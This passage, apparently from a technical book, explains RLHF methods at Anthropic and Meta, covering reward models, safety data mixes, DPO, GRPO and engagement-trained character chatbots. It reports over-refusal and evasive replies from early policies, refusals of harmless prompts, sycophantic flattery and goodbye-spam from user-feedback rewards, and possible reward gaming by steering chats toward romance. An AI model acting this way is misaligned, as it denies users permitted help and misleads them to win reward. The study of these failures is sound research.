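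A second experiment controlled for these differences. One policy used the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the context-distilled model, and the other used the same number in total, about 15,000 from each of the three generations. Both had the same training settings. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so its advantage did not come from having more data.

It is harder to tell how much of the advantage came from the weekly policies. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which had already improved the answers without reinforcement learning. Each run also took some of its training prompts from its own comparisons, so the prompts differed between runs. The group of workers changed during the project, probably for the better, so later labels may have been more accurate regardless of which model was being judged. The experiment supports collecting comparisons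 on improved models, but gives no evidence that a week is a better interval than a month.

OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning to reduce the alignment tax. Anthropic did not, yet its 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models generally improved on benchmarks when the prompt contained no worked examples, while its smaller models got worse. The two projects mostly used different tests and question formats, so these results do not show that InstructGPT's extra pretraining was unnecessary.

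### Balancing helpful and harmless

Workers labelled helpfulness and harmlessness in separate conversations. When red-teaming, they chose the more harmful of two answers, and the reward model learned to prefer the other one. The two kinds of data conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on red-teaming data did far worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer.

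Bai and colleagues therefore trained a single reward model on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data. They tested mixtures in steps of 10%, always with 42,000 comparisons, and found that large models handled almost any mixture well. Raising the weight of the harmlessness data from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the largest. Average accuracy was higher with a weight of 2 or 3 than with equal weights. Meta later trained a separate reward model for safety.

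A good mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data for the reward model did not guarantee a good balance in the policy. Early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything sensitive. They recommended therapy, for example, to users who expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn, and it earned nearly the highest harmlessness scores in the data, while helpfulness still had room to improve. The team partly corrected this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

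The way workers had labelled the data made a better correction difficult. Because they always continued from the more harmful answer, the conversations taught the reward model what to avoid but contained few thoughtful replies to dangerous requests, such as explaining a refusal or talking someone out of a bad idea, which Bai and colleagues informally call "hostage negotiation". They recommend having workers choose the best answer instead. The weekly phase didn't add such examples, since all 22,000 of its comparisons were about helpfulness.

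### AI feedback and written principles

Changing what counted as harmless would have meant waiting for thousands of new human labels. One aim of *Constitutional AI* was to avoid that delay by having a model produce the labels from a short list of written principles, called the constitution.

The method brought back a supervised stage. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harm, then criticised and rewrote its own answers according to principles drawn at random from a set of 16. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones, so that reinforcement learning had a better starting point and needed less exploration. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers, and another model judged which was less harmful according to one of the principles. The team trained the reward model on these 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296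 human comparisons on helpfulness, then ran RLHF as usual.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than the one trained on human harmlessness labels, and it was almost never evasive. Part of its lead came from new instructions, which told workers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The older assistant's reward model was trained on labels collected before that change, which probably rewarded evasion. That assistant's harmlessness ratings even fell late in training, apparently because it became more evasive.

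Overoptimisation still occurred with AI labels. With too much training, the new assistant judged people harshly or ended its replies with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, though they judged this only by reading samples. AI labels made this kind of maintenance easier, because the team could edit a few sentences and have a model label the comparisons again.

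Anthropic says it has trained its Claude models with versions of this method since 2023. In January 2026 it replaced the list of separate principles with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Anthropic expects reasons to carry over to unfamiliar situations better than rules, though it keeps some fixed prohibitions. Claude uses the document to generate training data, such as conversations, suitable answers and rankings of possible answers, which Anthropic can use for later versions.

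Developers can also introduce written principles earlier in training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about such principles after pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning. Two models given the same fine-tuning afterwards could adopt different values, depending on which principles their documents discussed.

Anthropic still uses human comparisons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, lists choosing between answers, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs crowdworkers do to improve its models.

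## Llama 2 and Llama 3: five rounds, then six

Anthropic had collected about 162,000 comparisons by the end of its weekly phase. In 2023, Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for Llama 2, a family of models whose weights it released publicly, and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model. The following year, it ran six rounds for Llama 3, using a simpler procedure in each. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, and the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion.

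*Llama 2* (2023) reports using no data from Meta's users. Meta also trained all five versions before release, so the new comparisons helped the reward model keep up with an improving policy, but not with changes in what users wanted.

### A small set of demonstrations

Meta began supervised fine-tuning of Llama 2 with public instruction data. Much of the third-party data had too little variety or quality for a chat assistant, so the team set aside millions of examples and paid vendors for a few thousand carefully written ones, which notably improved the model. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, about twice as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

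The team also compared 180 handwritten answers with the fine-tuned model's own answers to the same prompts. The model's answers were often as good, which suggested that annotators' time would be better spent on comparisons. The check was small, and its result reflects those annotators more than demonstrations in general, since the team had already seen that data from different vendors could produce markedly different models.

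Lambert warns in the RLHF Book that a few thousand demonstrations may not be enough. A small set can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, he writes, but the gains do not always carry over to harder tasks.

### Fourteen batches of comparisons

An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose one. The answers came from two variants of the model, sampled at different temperatures (temperature sets how random the choice of each token is). The annotator also rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Annotators followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For safety, they tried to provoke a bad answer and then chose the safer of the two, whereas Anthropic's red-teamers had chosen the more harmful one.

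The first batch held 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, because Meta added annotators and they became faster with practice. The annotators started with simple prompts and moved to harder ones. Before training each new version, the team collected comparisons of the latest models' answers, as Anthropic had done.

Reward model accuracy rose as the batches arrived and had not levelled off by the last one. Larger reward models also did better with the same amount of data. Each batch made the data both larger and fresher, so these results can't separate the two effects.

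The final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63% of held-out helpfulness comparisons, well below the 72% that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT. Its accuracy ranged from 81% when one answer was significantly better to 55% when the difference was negligible. As the policy improved, the share of pairs with nearly equal answers rose sharply. Such pairs lower average accuracy, so a team that watched only the average could wrongly conclude that the reward model was getting worse.

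### A margin in the loss

The standard reward model loss treats a narrow win and a decisive one alike. Meta used the strength ratings by subtracting a margin m from the difference in scores. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B,

loss = −log[ 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) − m)) ]

If A leads by 1 point, the loss is 0.31 without a margin, 0.69 with a margin of 1, and 2.13 with a margin of 3. The higher loss makes training keep pushing the scores apart. Meta tested a small margin, from 1 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better", and a large one, from 3 down to 0. The table gives the helpfulness reward model's accuracy in percent.

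| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margin added about half a point on average. It also pushed scores towards the extremes, which could cause trouble later because PPO is sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

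### Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety

Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, whereas Anthropic had trained a single one on its conflicting helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each of Meta's reward models started from a checkpoint of the chat model, so that it would have the same knowledge as the model it scored. A mismatch in knowledge might have led it to reward invented facts.

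Meta trained both reward models on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. Half of the helpfulness model's data came from safety comparisons and public datasets, and about a tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. On held-out safety comparisons, the safety model was only slightly more accurate than the helpfulness model (64.5% versus 62.8%). When Meta also trained the safety model to label each answer as safe or unsafe, the share of unsafe answers it caught rose from 73% to 90%.

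PPO needs a single reward, so Meta combined the two scores, each between 0 and 1, with a rule:

- If the prompt carries a safety tag, or the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

If an answer to an untagged cooking question scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, its reward is 0.8. If it scored 0.1 for safety, its reward would be 0.1, however helpful it was. At the 0.15 threshold, 89% of the answers the rule flagged were unsafe, but it missed 45% of the unsafe ones. The tags made up for some of these misses, because on a tagged prompt the safety score was used whatever its value. Meta then rescaled the combined rewards to a standard spread, which made training more stable and kept the rewards in proportion to the KL penalty.

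To test how safety training affected helpfulness, Meta kept the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and increased the safety data in steps from none to about 100,000. Safety scores rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, though both scores came from Meta's own reward models. The model also refused more harmless requests. Such refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on a set of 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

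### Rejection sampling, then PPO

Up to the fourth version, Meta trained the policy by rejection sampling alone, using the best reward model it had at the time. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers, and Meta trained the smaller models on the highest-scoring ones.

Rejection sampling draws many answers to each prompt, but all of them come from the policy as it stood at the start of the round. PPO, as Meta ran it, generates one answer per prompt, from a policy just updated on the previous batch. Meta's researchers note that repeated rounds make this difference smaller. For the last version they used both, running PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced.

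The PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so a run took 18 to 37 hours. For rejection sampling after RLHF, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers was about 1.2 to 1.3, and the team had to readjust it as the model changed. RLHF reduced the variety of answers to factual questions more than it did for creative prompts.

Meta checked for overoptimisation by scoring the policies with a second reward model, trained on public preference data. Its scores did not diverge from those of the main reward models, and Meta suggests that frequent updates may have helped. However, Meta had also trained the main reward models partly on public data, so the second one was not fully independent. Like Anthropic, Meta also had annotators compare answers from old and new models, which gave a win rate at no extra cost.

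The final human evaluation used about 4,000 prompts, none of which were coding or reasoning tasks. The 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so the two were about level.

### Forgetting between versions

Meta trained the third version only on answers that the second had generated. It was better overall but worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. From the fourth version on, Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. The researchers write that this improved performance considerably and fixed the problem, but they give no figures.

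A likely cause is that each new version started again from the base model, so it could learn what earlier versions had gained in RLHF only from the training data. If the second version's answers contained few good rhymes, the third had few to learn from. The reward model had trained on every batch of comparisons, but it could only choose among the answers it received.

Meta's researchers found the fault by reading the model's output. An average reward can rise while a rare skill gets worse, so a team that relies on the average may not notice. The researchers may also have missed other losses.

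### One round of Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a cycle that Meta ran six times. Annotators again compared answers from two different models and rated how strongly they preferred one. They could then improve the preferred answer, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. This produced a three-way ranking, with the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. As the models improved, the team asked for harder prompts in areas where the models lagged.

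The Llama 3 team trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, except pairs of responses that annotators had rated as similar. It dropped the margin term from the loss because the term's benefit had shrunk as the data grew. The filtering may also have made the margin less useful, because most of the remaining preferences were strong.

Meta now used the reward model mainly to choose data for SFT. For each annotator's prompt, the best model from the previous round generated 10 to 30 answers, and the reward model picked one. Sometimes the answers came instead from the model that was strongest at a particular skill. For coding prompts, Meta used a specialist model trained on a further trillion tokens, mostly code. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained model, not the previous chat model, on the selected answers, synthetic data and a little human-curated material. They finished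 each round with DPO on the newest comparisons, and the resulting models generated answers for the next round.

The reward model also helped filter the SFT data. An example counted as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it the maximum score. The two scores often disagreed, but in Meta's internal test, accepting examples that met either criterion found more of the good ones than using one criterion alone.

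Human comparisons and SFT data covered different ground:

| Type of data | Share of comparisons | Share of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Exam-like questions | – | 8.1% |
| Long documents | – | 0.1% |

Code and reasoning had a larger place in SFT, where other checks could supplement the reward model. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own coding answers did not help and could make it worse. Meta therefore ran the code, returned any errors to the model and kept only the dialogues that passed every check, about a million in all. Roughly a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them. Filtering other coding answers with a strict Llama judge lowered benchmark scores because it removed too many hard prompts. The team fixed this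 by revising the hardest answers until they passed.

Meta also stopped using separate general reward models for helpfulness and safety. It handled safety through the mix of training data, adding both dangerous prompts and harmless ones that resembled them, such as how to steal the spotlight from a friend. The team tracked how often the model broke safety rules and how often it refused harmless requests. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach similar safety.

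### DPO instead of PPO

Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests of following precise instructions. The saving matters for a model with 405 billion parameters, which occupies about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. PPO's four networks would take up about 3.2 terabytes if all were that large, while DPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

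Simplicity also mattered. In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert quotes a team member as saying that the loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO gave the best results and was easy to reproduce. Groups working on code, mathematics and other skills could each add data to the same loop without waiting for the others. Lambert thought that DPO was easier to scale but that reinforcement learning on newly generated answers could ultimately give better results.

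DPO's usual weakness is that it compares answers from an earlier model rather than from the one being trained. Meta reduced this mismatch by using mainly the latest batches, whose answers came from the best models of the previous round. But it trained the reward model on every batch, because that model had to score a wide range of answers.

Because the reward model only selected answers, the policy had less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. Picking the best of 30 answers shifts their distribution by a KL divergence of at most log 30 − 29/30, or about 2.4. In Anthropic's PPO runs, the divergence could approach 100. These shifts can accumulate over six rounds of selection, but each round began with a reward model trained on new comparisons.

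Meta made two changes to DPO itself. The first was to exclude from the loss the special tokens that mark where a message begins and ends. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so including them trained the model to make the same token both more and less likely. The researchers suspected that this caused models to repeat the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

The second change kept preferred answers from becoming less likely. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two answers. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 1 and that of the rejected answer falls by 3. The gap widens by 2, and with Meta's weight of 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.60, even though the model is now only 37% as likely as before to give the preferred answer. Meta penalised such a fall by adding the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, with a weight of 0.2.

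Finally, at each of the reward model, SFT and DPO stages, Meta averaged the parameters of models trained with different data or settings. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. Averaging also makes the outcome depend less on picking the best run, although the paper describes the method in one sentence and reports no measurements.

### The argument for spending on comparisons

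Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, explained his reasoning on the Latent Space podcast in July 2024. He had millions of dollars for annotation and no published guide to dividing it between demonstrations and comparisons. At first he planned to buy 100,000 more demonstrations and a small number of comparisons. Within a few weeks, human evaluation showed that the model's answers were mostly better than those the annotators wrote.

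Scialom's explanation is that a model trained on people's answers learns their mistakes too and cannot do much better than the best writers, whereas people can judge answers better than they write them. He says he is terrible at writing a haiku but can tell which of two he prefers. By comparing answers, annotators can therefore steer a model away from its worst answers and towards ones they could not have written. Comparisons are also cheaper and quicker to collect.

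The podcast's hosts asked Scialom how much of the improvement he credited to RLHF over supervised fine-tuning, and how he prioritized them. He answered "100% to RLHF". Lambert reads this as a rule for the annotation budget, but Scialom went on to say that Llama 2 had needed about 10,000 demonstrations before RLHF could start. For Llama 3, the final Llama 2 model wrote the initial answers, because new answers written by people would have been worse.

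That history weakens the broad form of the argument. Llama 3 still relied heavily on SFT, with more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. Meta still used demonstrations, though it no longer paid people to write most of them. The argument applies best where a model already writes better than the people a company can hire.

Comparisons are less useful when both answers are bad, because choosing between two broken programs does not show the model a working one. Scialom raised this objection himself and pointed to the editing step, which turns a comparison into a demonstration when neither answer is good enough. Annotators who trained Llama 3 to use tools such as search engines could likewise rewrite a message if both versions had major problems. Even for code, Scialom thought comparisons generally gave better results for the money, partly because human programmers also make mistakes.

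Comparisons may also be harder to reuse. Lambert reports that his former team at Hugging Face, working under a small contract, tried to apply preference data from one model to another and failed. Good answers transfer more easily, and Meta used those from Llama 2 to start Llama 3. A company that expects to change its base model should budget for collecting comparisons again. Lambert estimates, from the Llama 2 figures and rumours, that Meta spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1. He writes in the RLHF Book that many open projects could not afford even $100,000 to $1 million.

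Meta's evidence does not show which kind of data is better value for money, because neither Scialom nor the two papers describe a trial that spent the same amount on each. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) makes a similar comparison by dividing a fixed annotation budget between the two. But it covers only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and assumes the prompts already exist, whereas Meta paid annotators to write prompts for a much larger model.

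### Since Llama 3

Meta brought reinforcement learning back with Llama 4 in April 2025. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a compilation of public technical details, post-training began with light SFT, continued with reinforcement learning on newly generated answers and ended with light DPO. Meta said that SFT and DPO could over-constrain the model. Reinforcement learning has less variety to work with if the model has learned to imitate chosen answers too closely, which fits Lambert's view that DPO has a lower ceiling.

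Meta's next release, Muse Spark, came more than a year later. The newsletter Understanding AI doubts that the company's new team has matched its leading rivals at post-training, and predicts that once the team catches up, a culture focused on metrics will guide it poorly. By August 2026, Meta's *Llama 4* documentation page listed Muse Spark 1.2 alongside the older Llama models.

Developers used Llama 3.1 as a starting point for a long time. Meta built character chatbots on it, and Lambert and colleagues (2024), at the Allen Institute for AI, used it for Tülu 3 at all three sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. They published their data, code and evaluation tools, so outsiders could rerun the full recipe. Lambert and Timbers describe Olmo 3, from late 2025, as an update of that recipe for reasoning models, with separate branches for models that reason at length and models that answer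 directly.

Reinforcement learning now takes a larger share of training compute. For InstructGPT, PPO with pretraining updates used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. By the RLHF Book's figures, DeepSeek R1 used about 5% as much, or 147,000 GPU hours against 2.8 million for pretraining. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs.

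## Meta's character chatbots: what happens in one cycle

Meta paid annotators to write prompts and compare the answers for Llama 2 and Llama 3, but for its character chatbots it could also draw on conversations with the public. It launched these chatbots on Llama 3.1 through AI Studio, where anyone could give a character a name, a personality and a tone (Meta, 2024). Other people could talk to the character on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp or the web. In August 2026 Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters, but existing ones remain active and are moving to newer models.

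In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe the process that produced 15 versions of the underlying model between January 2024 and April 2025. The goal was engagement, which they measure as breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of days in a test on which the average user is active. Depth is the average total activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all during the test. Neither can serve directly as a reward in training, because a live test takes a week and gives one result for a whole model rather than a score for each answer. Much of the work in a cycle is therefore building models that predict which answers people will find engaging.

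### From live traffic to a training set

Vendors, user researchers and content specialists try each finished version in an internal interface and give targeted feedback, while the public has millions of conversations with it. Material from both groups goes into the next version.

There are far too many public conversations to use in full, so the team reduces them. First, safety and privacy filters remove unsuitable material, including details that could identify someone. Next, a model called DRAMA-1B converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Finally, clustering discards near-duplicates so that thousands of almost identical greetings don't fill the dataset.

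In the third step, the team applies quotas. At least 10% of the samples must be first turns, because the opening reply shapes a user's first impression. No character may supply more than 3% of the conversations. The team also adjusts the mix of languages, regions, conversation lengths, user goals, prompt quality and difficulty to match live traffic or reach a chosen target.

Quotas make the training data less like actual use. Suppose one character accounts for 12% of live traffic but 3% of the labelled data. Tang, Chen and He's formula gives a prompt factor of √(0.12²/0.03 + 0.88²/0.97), or about 1.13, so the upper bound on the reward model's error in live use is 13% higher than with a proportional sample. But the reward model learns from a wider range of characters and depends less on whichever one is popular that month.

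### What annotators do

Annotators see the character's description, the conversation so far and one or more possible replies. In static annotation, they judge the last reply in someone else's conversation. In interactive annotation, they talk to the character themselves and judge its replies at every turn. They may answer questions about a reply, rank two replies by how engaging they are, or rewrite a poor one. The questions change as the product does, but annotators have always been asked whether the model refused a harmless request and whether it used a stock phrase.

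In a separate group of tasks, annotators test whether the model stays in character. They mildly challenge it and tag replies that contradict the character's description. If both candidate replies fail, they write a new one, as with Llama 3.

Whether a reply is engaging is partly a matter of taste, so Nie and colleagues tested how much disagreement between annotators matters. Three people independently judged each pair in a sample from user traffic. The team trained reward models on only the unanimous pairs, on all labels including conflicting ones, or on one randomly chosen label per pair. On test pairs with unanimous labels, all three pointwise reward models (explained below) were about 71% accurate, compared with 67% without this training. On test pairs with one randomly chosen label, they were 59% to 60% accurate, almost the same as without this training.

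Extra labels are therefore worth collecting for the test set, where noise can hide an improvement, but they made no visible difference in the training set. Nie and colleagues limit this finding to engagement. Tasks that depend on factual accuracy may need stricter label agreement in training too.

### Two reward models

The team trains two reward models on the comparisons, each starting from Llama 3.1 70B. The pointwise model gives each reply its own score, using the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier. The pairwise model reads two replies together and puts out a single number s, from which

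P(first reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

During training, the better reply appears first or second at random, so that the model cannot learn to favour a position.

Reinforcement learning uses the pointwise model, which can score eight replies in eight steps, whereas comparing every pair would take 28. Pointwise scores also always give a consistent ranking, while the pairwise model can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. However, the pairwise model can compare the details of two replies directly, and it was one to two points more accurate on unanimous pairs in the agreement experiment.

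The team keeps both models to check new versions. The policy trains against the pointwise model, so a high pointwise win rate may only reflect overoptimisation. The pairwise model is a more independent check because it did not supply the reward. However, the two models would share any bias in their labels, as in Anthropic's test with two halves of its data.

The reward models also needed frequent retraining. The table gives the pointwise model's accuracy, in percent, on static comparisons from four batches collected in late 2024. Each row adds a batch to the training data.

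| Latest training batch | September test | October test | November test | December test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

In the first two cases, a reward model that was 72% accurate on the latest batch in its training data was 56% or 57% accurate on the next batch. For interactive comparisons, accuracy on the next batch was lower, between 50% and 55%, which is close to chance. It rose to between 63% and 67% once the team had trained on that batch.

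Each new batch can differ in its prompts and in the models that wrote the replies, and the table can't separate their effects. It does show that new data did not reduce the model's accuracy on old data. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant, so that labels from different months did not contradict each other.

### Predicting what users will do

Users also leave feedback without being asked when they continue or abandon a conversation, react with a heart or a thumb, or write a comment. The team trained models, mostly with 8 billion parameters, to predict such signals from a conversation and a reply. Two of these predictions were reliable enough to use: the probability that the user continues within ten minutes and the probability of a thumbs-up. In a small study, both agreed closely with the preference reward model about which versions were better.

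Even so, the team kept them out of reinforcement learning because of four biases:

- Feedback comes late. Users tend to ignore a useful clarifying question and reward the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favours long answers over questions.
- Users often give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when flattery and kind goodbyes are common. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.
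- The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A signal model can therefore predict well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply.
- A user who was already happy is more likely to react well, so the latest reply gets credit for earlier turns.

The last two biases depend largely on the conversation rather than the reply. GRPO subtracts the average score for each prompt, which should cancel any bonus that every reply to that prompt receives. But a policy could still earn a higher score by changing the type of conversation, such as by steering a chat about recipes towards romance.

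Another team at Meta did train on a user signal, the heart or "Love" reactions from users of Meta AI, the company's general assistant (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about 0.1% of messages received a Love reaction, so the team raised the share of such messages in the training data to 10%. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions, and tested different weights for the Love reward on live users.

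| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. So the trained models became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. At the highest weight, the model sometimes answered unclear messages with repeated goodbyes.

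Nie and colleagues used their signals as extra scores when selecting answers for SFT, and write that this prevented overoptimisation. But Han and colleagues' result shows that selection alone does not prevent it, since they also trained by selecting answers, repeatedly taking the best of four over roughly 10,000 steps with a KL penalty. The amount of selection and the weight on the signal probably matter more.

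User signals are safer for evaluation than for training. Before training on Love reactions, Han and colleagues checked ten earlier models and found a correlation of 0.95 between the predicted scores and the actual changes in reactions. The predictor is therefore a useful test for a new release, as long as nobody has trained the release to score well on it.

### Rejection sampling, SFT and a small DPO patch

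Once the reward models are ready, the team uses rejection sampling to build new demonstrations from recent traffic. For each prompt, it chooses the most suitable model from a pool of candidates to write the replies. It keeps the highest-scoring reply if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise discards the prompt.

The pool includes models with 405 billion parameters, which the team developed in parallel but did not deploy. The public uses only the 70-billion-parameter models, which are cheaper to run, so rejection sampling is also a way to give them some of the larger models' ability.

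Suppose three replies to a prompt score 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7. With a threshold of 1.0, the second becomes a demonstration. With a threshold of 1.2, no reply qualifies and the prompt is dropped. The threshold keeps poor replies out of the training data, but it also removes prompts that no candidate handled well. It may remove some good replies too, since Nie and colleagues found elsewhere that longer conversations receive systematically lower scores, and a single threshold would tend to exclude them.

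An earlier experiment, described in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), skipped the training step and used a reward model to choose the best of several replies each time a user wrote. The developers measured the effect on conversation length and on how many users returned over 30 days. Meta's approach takes more preparation, but the deployed model generates only one reply each time.

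SFT starts from Llama 3.1 70B and uses a mixture of selected replies from internal chats and public traffic, safety data, examples of using tools such as search and image generation, examples aimed at particular failures, and Llama 3.1's own SFT data. The Llama 3.1 data helps preserve general abilities such as mathematics, which character chats rarely exercise.

A short round of DPO follows, on a small set of comparisons about safety and image generation, plus some from Llama 3.1. DPO was the main way to train on preferences in Llama 3. Here, Meta uses it to fix urgent safety and style problems, and relies mainly on reinforcement learning to improve engagement.

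Some problems needed changes at several stages. For example, the model often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. The team built SFT and DPO data from these failures, but it also had to collect new comparisons because the reward model scored English replies to Hindi prompts too highly. Otherwise, reinforcement learning could have brought the problem back. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

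Some replies also repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. To reduce this, the team excluded the end-of-turn token from the DPO loss, as with Llama 3, and penalised long replies in reinforcement learning. These loops became 58% less common in live traffic.

### GRPO with a moving reference model

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which rates each answer against a group of answers to the same prompt, to train a model on mathematics. An answer's advantage is

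A = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their mean score is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the update uses PPO's clipped objective. Training makes the fourth answer more likely and the first two less likely.

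InstructGPT subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly in the loss. Zhang and Ba (2026) explain in *EMA Policy Gradient* that a penalty in the reward makes each token's update depend on how far all the later tokens depart from the reference model, while a penalty in the loss makes it depend only on that token's own departure. They found that putting the penalty in the loss works better for long chains of reasoning.

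Meta's version corrects for a delay in large training systems, where some machines generate answers while others update the policy, so the answers may come from a slightly older copy. If that copy gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the trainer's copy gives it 0.12, the token appeared less often than it would have under the trainer's copy, so the correction multiplies its contribution by 1.2. *LlamaRL* (2025), the source of this correction, caps the multiplier. The cap introduces some bias but stops a few tokens with extreme multipliers from dominating an update.

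Meta also replaced the fixed reference model with a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints. Zhang and Ba write the update as

new reference = η × old reference + (1 − η) × current policy

where the average is over the models' parameters and η is slightly below 1. If η is 0.99 and the policy moves steadily, the reference follows about 100 steps behind. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves rather than how far it can go in total.

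For small language models, Zhang and Ba found that a moving reference, combined with a better estimate of the KL divergence, beat ordinary GRPO. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 50.8% to 53.9%. These tasks had answers a program could check. With a learned reward model, a fixed reference also keeps answers close to those the reward model has seen. A moving reference gradually lets the answers move away from them, so the reward model has to stay accurate as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that, in each round, resets the reference to the current policy and trains the reward model further on the policy's new answers, mixed with 10% old data.

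Nie and colleagues simplified the problem by having the policy write only the last reply in a fixed conversation, since a full dialogue would require a simulated user. Anthropic trained in much the same way and found that the reward model predicted larger gains than people saw in whole conversations. Nie and colleagues accept the mismatch but try to limit it by using conversations with recent versions of the model.

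### Testing the design choices

The team tested some of its choices on live users, randomly assigning each person to one of two models for a week. The choice of prompts for reinforcement learning had the largest effect. Two models started from the same checkpoint, but one trained on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on the newer conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth.

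Nie and colleagues attribute this to training near the current policy, since the earlier turns in the newer conversations came from a model much like the one in training. But those conversations also reflected users' more recent requests. The test therefore supports using fresh conversations, but it doesn't show whether the change in the model or the change in requests mattered more.

Replacing online DPO with GRPO had a smaller effect, raising breadth by 1.52%. Unlike standard DPO, online DPO generates new answers during training, but it learns only from pairs of answers. GRPO uses the scores of a whole group of answers, which Nie and colleagues think gives it more detailed information. They report no margin of error for this comparison. In their tests of whole versions after launch, the margin for breadth ranged from about 0.4 to 2.4 points, so a gain of this size could fall inside or outside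 the margin, depending on the number of users.

Other evidence also suggests that the choice between these two algorithms matters little. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared them on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On AlpacaEval, an automated test of open-ended answers, online DPO won 83% of comparisons and GRPO 75%, while DPO on answers generated in advance won only 53%. The two online methods performed about equally on mathematics. DPO still won 82% on AlpacaEval when the model generating the answers was updated only every ten steps. Most of the gain came from training on recent answers, which fits Meta's use of ordinary DPO only as a patch.

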